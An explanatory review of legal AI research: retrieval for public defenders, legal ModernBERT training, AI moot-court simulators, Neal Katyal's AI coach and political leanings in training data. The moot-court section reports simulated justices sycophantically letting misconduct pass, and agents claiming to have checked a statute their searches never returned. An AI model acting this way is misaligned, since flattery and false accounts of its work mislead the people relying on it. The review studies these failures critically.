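The obvious way to improve these scores is to fine-tune on legal search data, and two suitable datasets already existed. One was Stammbach's LePaRD, in which a model reads a judge's paragraph and must find the passage quoted next. The other was BarExam-QA, built from American bar exam questions by Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*. Zheng and Henderson worked on both BarExam-QA and the defender study, so the Princeton group was testing its own members' datasets.

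A BarExam-QA query is a short invented story followed by a legal question. In one, a plaintiff calls a witness to testify that a car ran a red light, the witness denies it, and the plaintiff calls a second witness to contradict the first. The model has to search about 900,000 passages for one that supports the right answer. A law student found the supporting passages by hand for the roughly 1,200 questions in the public part of the benchmark. The story and the passage usually share few words, so keyword search does badly.

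The researchers fine-tuned four of the smaller models on each dataset, five times with different random seeds. Fine-tuning on either dataset lowered average Recall@5 on the defenders' searches. With BarExam-QA, three of the four models improved slightly, but a larger drop in the fourth pulled down the average.

This is probably because these queries are too different from what defenders type. A model that learns to match long stories or judges' paragraphs may lose some of its ability to handle a query like "803(c)(27)". Zheng and colleagues had warned that bar exam questions are stylized and may not resemble the facts attorneys encounter. They had also criticized datasets built from citations for their unrealistic queries. Another problem with LePaRD is that a few famous passages dominate it. *GuRE* (2025) reports that the top 1% of LePaRD's passages account for 16 to 17% of the examples.

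Others have made similar complaints. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) gives the example of Donoghue v Stevenson, a case about a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a snail in it. Judges all over the world cite it for points of law unrelated to snails, so a test that asks a model to find the facts of a case from a judgment that cites it is mostly impossible and of little practical use. This criticism applies less to LePaRD, which asks models to find the quoted sentences themselves. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (Butler, Butler and Malec, 2025) argued that scores on existing benchmarks can fail to predict how well a model searches in practice, and offered a larger and more varied collection. But according to the Princeton group, none of the US datasets in that collection has queries from real users either. The defender study is better evidence for the complaint because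 it tested the models on questions typed by working lawyers.

### Synthetic queries and legal reasoning

The group next tried to generate suitable training data by showing the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 four real examples and prompting it to write a query for each paragraph in the collection. One result was "What happens when a country refuses to honor an international arbitration award?", a reasonable question that a public defender is unlikely to ask. Training on these queries improved scores on BarExam-QA and LePaRD but substantially lowered them on the defenders' searches.

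For a second, curated set, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the defenders' pairs of queries and relevant paragraphs to teach it to write queries in their style, such as "waiver of rights by defendant with limited English proficiency". The fine-tuned reranker then discarded weak pairs. Another filter removed paragraphs that only stated facts or procedure, or came from a table of contents, because defenders had rarely been shown such paragraphs as useful results. Training on this set raised scores on both the private and the public data.

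They also expanded the queries, which Zheng and colleagues had found helpful on BarExam-QA. Llama first writes a short analysis of each query the way law students learn to, by naming the issue, stating the rule, applying it and drawing a conclusion. It then writes a longer version of the query. For example, one defender searched for consent given after police threatened to call DYFS, New Jersey's former child protection agency. The expanded query adds "coercion," "duress" and a leading Supreme Court case on voluntary consent. If Llama gets the law wrong here, the result is a poor search rather than a false statement in a brief.

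Using the curated data and expanded queries together raised E5-large-v2's score on the PD dataset from 27.4% to 36.3%, almost level with the far larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B. An earlier version of the paper also reports a smaller gain on the private data, from 29.6% to 33.7%.

The model that wrote the curated queries had learned from the same defenders' queries that make up the test. It may have picked up their topics and wording as well as their style, in which case the gain would be smaller for queries from another office. The search model is small, but a 70-billion-parameter model has to rewrite each query before the search starts, so an office that hosts its own system would have to run both.

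Replacing E5-large-v2 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with no legal training, gains 9.7 points, slightly more than the 8.9 from curated data and expansion. These results don't really support the group's conclusion that progress in this kind of search may depend less on model size than on suitable data. The researchers did not fine-tune the large models, so nobody knows whether combining the two approaches would add their gains together. Without fine-tuning, expansion helped the smaller models but lowered the scores of the larger ones.

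*CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), which compared 46 search configurations on Canadian case law, also gives some support to large general models. Kanon-2, an embedding model specialized for law, did slightly worse than general models from the Gemini, Gemma and Qwen families. Keyword search did much worse than embeddings.

### Rerankers against a simple baseline

The group also used the defenders' ratings to test how well six rerankers marked paragraphs as relevant or not. It scored them by F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of paragraphs marked relevant that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant paragraphs that are marked relevant.

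The baseline labeled every paragraph relevant, which gave it a precision of 67.1% (the share of paragraphs that were relevant), a recall of 100% and an F1 of 80.3. Only one of the six unmodified rerankers beat it. The table shows some of the results on the 20% of queries that the group held back for testing.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything relevant | 67.1 | 100 | 80.3 | 67.1 |
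| bge-reranker-large | 78.1 | 56.2 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 71.9 | 97.8 | 82.9 | 74.5 |
| The same after fine-tuning | 87.0 | 89.9 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

The rerankers' task was hard because they were given only paragraphs that the library had already picked as its best matches, so even the irrelevant ones were close to the subject. Most of the rerankers rejected too many relevant paragraphs, which lowers F1 sharply when two thirds of the paragraphs are relevant. Llama 3.1 had a lower F1 than the baseline but higher accuracy, 74.5% against 67.1%. F1 also depends on the cutoff a model uses to separate relevant paragraphs from irrelevant ones, whereas a reranker's main job is to put the more relevant paragraphs first. The poor scores therefore don't prove that these rerankers would make the search worse.

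The gain from fine-tuning is more convincing, because precision and accuracy both rose by more than ten points on queries the model had not seen in training. But only about 39 queries, a fifth of the 194, were held out.

### How far to trust the PD dataset

Models rank similarly on the public and private datasets, which is the main evidence that the public one can stand in for the private one. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, is 0.79 across the eight unmodified models and 0.84 across 20 fine-tuning experiments.

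Most of the agreement between the two rankings comes from the weaker models. The four small models are in the same order on both datasets, and every large model beats every small one. But the order of the four large models is nearly reversed. NV-Embed is first on the private data and last of the four on the public data, while E5-mistral drops from second to third and both Qwen models move up. Even if NV-Embed is left out because of its inflated score, the other three rank differently on the two datasets. The PD dataset can be used to distinguish weak models from strong ones, but an office choosing between strong models shouldn't rely on a gap of two or three points. The paper's confidence intervals don't show whether such gaps are reliable, because they reflect differences between training runs, not how much the scores might change with a different set of 170 queries.

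The two datasets are also not independent. They share their queries, the defenders' choices helped select the public candidates, and the reranker that ordered those candidates was trained on the defenders' ratings. That makes sense for a substitute, but some of the correlation comes from how the datasets were built.

Agreement between human annotators was modest. An independent annotator with law school experience judged 100 pairs of queries and paragraphs and agreed with the research team at a Cohen's kappa of 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone gave agreement on half the pairs, 0.36 would mean that they agreed on 68%. In two thirds of the disagreements, the independent annotator accepted a slightly relevant paragraph that the team had rejected. A stricter or looser standard changes the scores of all models but may have less effect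 on how they compare.

The filtering by models is harder to correct for. If the filters missed a relevant paragraph, no human ever saw it, and a better model that finds it gets no credit. The filtering may also favor models similar to the filters. The reranker that chose what the annotators read and the embedding model that ranked first are both from the Qwen3 family. This could be a coincidence. One way to check would be to have people judge the top results of several unrelated models.

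Finally, all the queries come from one office in New Jersey, and some refer to rules or statutes that exist only in that state. The authors advise other offices to verify the results locally. Even so, the PD dataset is the only one of the nine US datasets they compared that has both real queries and answers checked by people.

### A BERT model trained on court opinions

Researchers can train a model on legal text before fine-tuning it for a specific task. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, published in June 2026, Stammbach and Henderson tested whether this still helps. BERT models represent text as numbers instead of writing new text. ModernBERT, a recent version, was trained on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 500 times as many as the original BERT, so further training on legal text might have added little.

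They continued its training on 8.3 million US court opinions. The method hides 30% of the tokens in a passage and trains the model to predict them from the words on both sides. The amount of text is uncertain because the paper gives 13 billion words in one place and 13 billion tokens in another, while the defender study gives 30 billion tokens. Each training run took 60 to 72 hours on a single graphics processor, which is little computation by the standards of the field.

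They also trained models from scratch on the same opinions, using a vocabulary made for legal text. They then fine-tuned all versions, in "base" and "large" sizes, on four tasks. Two are search tasks, scored by Recall@10. The other two, scored by F1, are SCOTUS, which requires sorting Supreme Court opinions into 14 subject areas, and CaseHOLD, which requires choosing the correct statement of what a cited case decided.

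| Task | Base | Base + opinions | Base from scratch | Large | Large + opinions | Large from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOTUS | 65.3 | 67.5 | 63.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 63.4 |
| CaseHOLD | 74.8 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 75.0 |
| LePaRD | 70.6 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 74.8 | 73.4 |
| BarExam-QA | 2.6 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 11.8 | 10.5 |

The extra training helped in every case, usually by about one to three points. Training from scratch did worse on the two classification tasks, although it had often worked best for earlier legal BERT models. The authors suspect that training on two trillion tokens of general text now outweighs the benefit of starting with legal text. ModernBERT's ordinary vocabulary also handles legal text well, and needs only 1.9% more tokens than the legal vocabulary for the same opinions. On the search tasks, however, the base model trained from scratch came first,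 perhaps because exact legal terms matter more there. The SCOTUS scores for the two from-scratch models are identical, including the margins of error, which looks like a copying mistake.

Reading longer texts improved scores on the SCOTUS task more than legal training did. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens at once, enough for a typical opinion, while the original BERT accepted only 512. Using the full length raised the base model's score by 8.5 points, compared with 2.2 from training on court opinions. In a fill-in-the-blank test, legal training made the large model better at American legal terms but worse at those of the European Court of Human Rights.

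For defenders' searches, the Princeton group fine-tuned the large model on the curated synthetic queries. The version with court opinions reached 23.4% Recall@5 on the PD dataset, compared with 18.7% for the ordinary version. On the private data, the gain was only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error, so the benefit to New Jersey's defenders is doubtful.

The same experiment compares the training sets clearly, because ModernBERT can barely search before fine-tuning. On the private data, the ordinary large model reached 1.0% after training on BarExam-QA, 6.9% after LePaRD, 10.9% after the naive synthetic queries and 20.3% after the curated ones. Even the naive queries evidently help this model learn legal search, although they harm models that are already good at it. E5-large-v2, which its developers had trained to match related texts, scores 29.6% on the same data with no legal training,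 so an office that wants a small search model would do better to start with E5.

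## Testing simulated judges and the politics of training data

### A model in the judge's seat

Appellate judges interrupt lawyers with questions, so lawyers rehearse in a moot court, a practice hearing in which other people play the judges. Clients with enough money can hire former judges for this. In the documentary *The Fight*, the civil rights lawyer Dale Ho rehearses in front of a mirror, turning over index cards of questions at random. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could play Supreme Court justices for lawyers who can't afford a practice panel. Public defenders had told the Princeton group that help preparing for court would be useful.

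The test uses transcripts from 62 Supreme Court cases, divided into 168 sections that each begin with one lawyer's opening statement. A simulator receives the facts of the case, the legal question, the conversation so far and the name of the next justice to speak, and must write what that justice would say. The paper's main text dates the cases to the first half of 2024, but an appendix places them in the Court's 2024–25 term. The appendix is evidently right, because one of the examples is Commissioner v. Zuch, a tax case argued in April 2025.

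The researchers built eight simulators. Five are models that answer directly from a prompt: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b. The simplest prompt is an instruction to act as a named justice. A longer one adds a paragraph on the justice's legal philosophy and political leaning. Another is set at the final of a student competition and includes instructions to humble the contestants and call out their smallest errors.

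The other three simulators are agents built on Gemini, GPT-4o and gpt-oss. Before answering, an agent can take up to ten steps to reason, look up a justice's voting record, or search the case filings and a collection of web pages about the case and the Court. The paper does not mention filtering these pages by date, so some may have reported what the justices actually asked.

Simulated questions are difficult to score because a justice could reasonably ask many different things at any point. An excellent question can have nothing in common with the transcript, so comparing the two for wording or meaning would unfairly mark it wrong. The group therefore used 20 measures in two layers. The first layer tests realism, which the researchers consider necessary but not sufficient for good practice. The second tests whether the questions would be useful for training, based on the legal issues they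 raise, their variety, their tone and whether they catch bad logic.

### What the simulators did well

Law students and graduate students researching AI and law judged how realistic the questions were. They read an argument up to a certain point and compared two possible next remarks, then picked the more realistic one, declared a tie or rejected both. Each remark came from either the real justice or one of the eight simulators. Each of these nine sources appeared in 152 comparisons, and its weighted win rate is (wins + ½ × ties) / 152. The table also gives the simulators' ranks on three other tests.

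| Contestant | Weighted win rate | Rank on misconduct | Rank on issue coverage | Rank on fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, agent | 55.6% | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3, prompted | 54.6% | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 51.0% | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 49.3% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Real justices | 41.1% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o, agent | 40.1% | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Qwen3, prompted | 35.5% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
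| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 32.9% | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, agent | 21.4% | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Four simulators scored higher than the justices. The scores are win rates against all other contestants, so Gemini's 55.6% and the Court's 41.1% don't come from a direct contest between the two. The authors warn against concluding that models outperform justices. They prompted the simulators to probe the lawyer's argument every time, whereas a real justice may make a neutral comment about procedure or logistics at that point. An annotator may then prefer the simulated question because it is more interesting.

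The real remark is realistic by definition, so annotators who marked it down were relying on their own idea of how justices talk. None of the authors or annotators had argued before an appellate court. Since each contestant was compared with eight others, 152 comparisons cover only about 19 moments in the arguments. Still, the result shows that simulated questions can seem plausible to law students, which is reason enough to run the other tests.

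A lawyer preparing for a hearing also wants to know which subjects will come up. For 30 sections, a model listed the legal issues raised in the real argument. Each simulator then responded to the opening statement three times as each of the nine justices, producing 27 questions. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the issues. When a question had to address every part of an issue, the best simulator covered only 41%.

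The case of Zuch illustrates the two standards. One issue was whether decisions by the US tax agency's Appeals Office are formal and binding, or informal with no future legal effect. A simulated question asked why a taxpayer could not appeal part of such a decision to the Tax Court. The grading model marked the question as touching on the issue but not covering it, because it didn't address the contrast between formal and informal decisions. Many good questions from real justices would probably fail the stricter standard too. The looser standard is generous, since a lawyer can prepare for a topic and still not be ready for the specific question. Neither standard measures how many of the 27 questions would waste the lawyer's time.

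The prompted version of gpt-oss-120b ranked first on the looser standard, but the grader was also gpt-oss-120b, which may have favored its own questions. Annotators noticed that this model often mistook which side the lawyer represented, which makes it of little use as a simulator for practice, however many issues it raises.

The simulators' questions were less varied than the justices'. The researchers sorted remarks into types under three different schemes and compared the mix of simulated remarks, P, with the mix of real ones, Q. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q and KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M). It is 0 when the two mixes are identical. The Gemini agent came closest to the justices overall, with values between 0.059 and 0.095. All of the simulators relied heavily on one or two types, such as criticism or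 questions about how far a legal principle extends. They rarely joked or used a question to signal something to another justice, but a lawyer can rehearse an argument without those.

The simulators did better at catching bad logic. The researchers used GPT-4o to help write lawyers' answers containing ten kinds of flaw, and the best simulators caught more than 80% of the examples for seven of those kinds. In one answer, a lawyer claimed that a client from a majority group would "always" face discrimination, and the Gemini agent playing Justice Alito challenged that word. All the simulators struggled to catch unrepresentative samples and confusion between absolute numbers and percentages.

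Being able to search the case filings helped the agents catch misstatements of law, but adding open web search did not reliably help. In some cases, an agent claimed to have looked at a statute when its search results did not contain the relevant information.

### Sycophancy in the simulated justices

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or accommodate the user when it should object. To test for it, the researchers replaced the lawyer's latest answer with one a justice would be expected to challenge. GPT-4o wrote 50 answers that broke courtroom decorum, 50 that provoked the justice politically and 50 in which the lawyer argued for the other side.

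In a case about what "final" meant in a 1946 rule, the invented lawyer suggested that everyone start wearing fedoras and smoking cigars in court. Llama's simulated justice was "not amused" and asked for a more substantive answer, while GPT-4o's ignored the remark and moved on to the text of the rule.

Even the best simulators challenged breaches of decorum less than 40% of the time, and they challenged political provocations and lawyers who switched sides less than 10% of the time.

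These figures may exaggerate the problem. For the political provocations, the grading model checked whether the justice called out inconsistent argument, so a justice who objected to the politics could still fail. The paper's example of a sycophantic response to a lawyer who switched sides is also debatable, because a polite judge might point out a contradiction the same way. Gemini's justice recalls the position the lawyer had defended "until a moment ago" and asks, "Is that still your position?"

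According to a footnote, the graders checked all the invented answers for all three kinds of misconduct. The percentages would be too low if they included answers that did not commit the misconduct in question, but a figure caption suggests that they include only answers that did. The grading alone is unlikely to explain the sycophancy, because annotators frequently described the prompted version of Gemini as too cooperative, even though it had the best average rank of all the simulators.

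The measure of tone did not detect this. Qwen3 labeled each remark as competitive, neutral or supportive, and by that measure every simulator was at least as competitive as the real justices. The label reflects how hard a remark presses the lawyer's argument. GPT-4o's question about the text of the 1946 rule challenges the lawyer's legal position, so it would probably count as competitive even though GPT-4o ignored an insult. The group also measured tone on the real transcripts, where the lawyers had rarely done anything outrageous that a justice could overlook.

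Anyone who measured only tone would have concluded that the simulators were tough enough. This is the best support for the paper's argument that no single measure is sufficient. The table also supports it, because ranks on one test are a poor guide to ranks on another.

What matters most is whether lawyers argue better after practicing with a simulator, and all 20 measures are proxies for that. Nobody in the study practiced with one. Models did most of the grading. The group chose Qwen3, which was also one of the models being graded, as its main grader by comparing four models' labels with human labels on just 144 examples.

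Judges in the lower courts, where most public defenders work, may be harder to simulate than the nine Supreme Court justices, who have long public records. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, but they aren't necessarily less sycophantic, because sycophancy comes partly from training models on human preferences. The group has released its code and data, so others can test newer models in the same way.

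### Neal Katyal's AI coach

Two months after the study came out, the lawyer Neal Katyal gave the idea much more publicity. Katyal, who has argued more than 50 cases at the Supreme Court, argued there against President Trump's tariffs in November 2025, and his side won 6–3. In a TED talk released in May 2026, he credited three human coaches and an AI system built with the legal AI company Harvey. Bloomberg Government's *Katyal’s Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* (2026) reported that Harvey denied having any arrangement with him to promote its services.

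Katyal said he had trained the system on every question the justices had asked in 25 years and everything they had written. According to Law360's *Shhh, What AI?*, he said it predicted Justice Gorsuch's question about the taxing power, Justice Kavanaugh's about the difference between tariffs and embargoes, and Justice Barrett's concerns about refunds. He also showed the audience a predicted question about license fees next to the one Barrett asked, and called the match "almost verbatim".

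In Reason's *Let's Talk about Neal Katyal's TED Talk*, the law professor Josh Blackman criticized the talk after going through its transcript. He pointed out that a question on the taxing power was easy to predict because the entire case was about it. Katyal had supposedly been ready for Barrett's question about licenses, but he asked her to repeat it and then backtracked. When Gorsuch asked about the Indian Commerce Clause, Katyal had no position. Lat (2026), in *Supremely Cringe*, noted that Sarah Isgur had also found apparent discrepancies between Katyal's account and the transcript of the argument.

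Judging the system would require the full list of questions it produced before the hearing, because a few successful predictions in a talk don't indicate how many others failed. The list would also be useful to law schools, since Harvey plans to offer them the system as Harvey Moot.

In *Facts & Fictions*, a post on the Princeton CITP blog, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues replied to Katyal. They thought his account was partly plausible, since most of their own simulators had touched on over 60% of the issues. But they saw the 41% figure as consistent with Blackman's criticism that many of Harvey's questions matched the real ones only in topic. They also warned that a lawyer who practiced only with AI might wrongly assume that some bad behavior was acceptable. Their claim that simulators almost never ask hypothetical questions goes further than the paper, which reports some under one of its three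 schemes.

The group did not test Harvey's system, so its results cannot confirm or refute Katyal's claims. A specialized product might avoid some of these weaknesses.

It is also unclear how much the worst failures would matter to an experienced advocate, who is unlikely to insult a justice or start arguing for the other side. Such an advocate is more likely to concede a point by accident under pressure. By Blackman's account, Katyal had to clarify during the exchange about licenses that he had not conceded a point. Tests built around small slips like this would better show lawyers whether a simulator is a good practice partner.

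### Political leanings in the training data

The longer prompts gave the simulated justices a political leaning, but models also tend to favor certain policies without an assigned role. Stammbach has studied models' political leanings outside the lab's legal projects. In 2024 he was first author of a paper on aligning models with diverse political viewpoints, and he later co-wrote *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025).

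Most companies keep their training data secret, so the study is limited to models with open data. The first version examined OLMo 2's training data, and the current one covers data used for OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. A model first learns language from a large body of text, called pre-training data, and then learns how to respond to users from a smaller set of examples, called post-training data.

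The researchers had two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, label randomly sampled documents as left, neutral or right. They prompted the models to consider partisan vocabulary, political positions and the choice of what to cover, and defined left and right in terms of US party politics. To check the labels, they used news articles that two experts had rated on a seven-point scale, with a third person settling disagreements. Each model alone matched the human label about 70% of the time.

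Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with ratios ranging from 1.66 to 6.29. Classifier errors probably don't explain this. The classifier, Qwen3.5, correctly labeled 51% of the left-leaning test articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones. If it makes similar mistakes on other web pages, the real imbalance is larger than the measured one.

The researchers also counted documents from a list of news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of the documents in RefinedWeb, a dataset used for Falcon2, compared with 0.22% from right-leaning outlets. This evidence is weaker because the list contained 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones.

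In the OLMo 2 data, much of the left-leaning text came from established outlets such as The Guardian and HuffPost, while right-leaning text came more from blogs and online communities such as FreeRepublic. The two sides often covered the same topics with different emphases. On climate, for example, left-leaning documents stressed urgency and scientific authority, and right-leaning ones stressed economic stability and national sovereignty.

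The researchers compared the data with the models' behavior on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. They scored a dataset's stance on each issue as (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it. A score of 1 means that all the documents that take a side support the policy, and −1 means that they all oppose it. The researchers measured the models' stances on the same issues from the models' answers.

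The average correlation between the data and the models was 0.88, although the correlation for Pythia was not statistically significant. With only eight issues, a single correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.98, so the link could be much weaker. The stance labels are also rough. In the first version, the model that assigned them had an average F1 of 65%, and only 53% on law and order.

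For OLMo 2, the correlation was already 0.88 before post-training and reached 0.93 afterward. The researchers took this as a sign that political leanings form mainly during pre-training, but they could not tell whether post-training strengthened the leanings or just made the models' answers more consistent.

The paper's first version called the correlations "compelling evidence" that training data strongly shapes behavior, though it acknowledged that they did not establish causation. The current version describes them as associative, not causal, which is all the design can support. The datasets take similar stances on many issues, and so do models from different developers, so a model's answers might correlate well even with a dataset it was never trained on. To show causation, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on data with different political mixes and compare their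 answers. The first version suggested removing heavily politicized text before training to reduce bias. Doing this for only one of two otherwise identical models would also test the causal claim.
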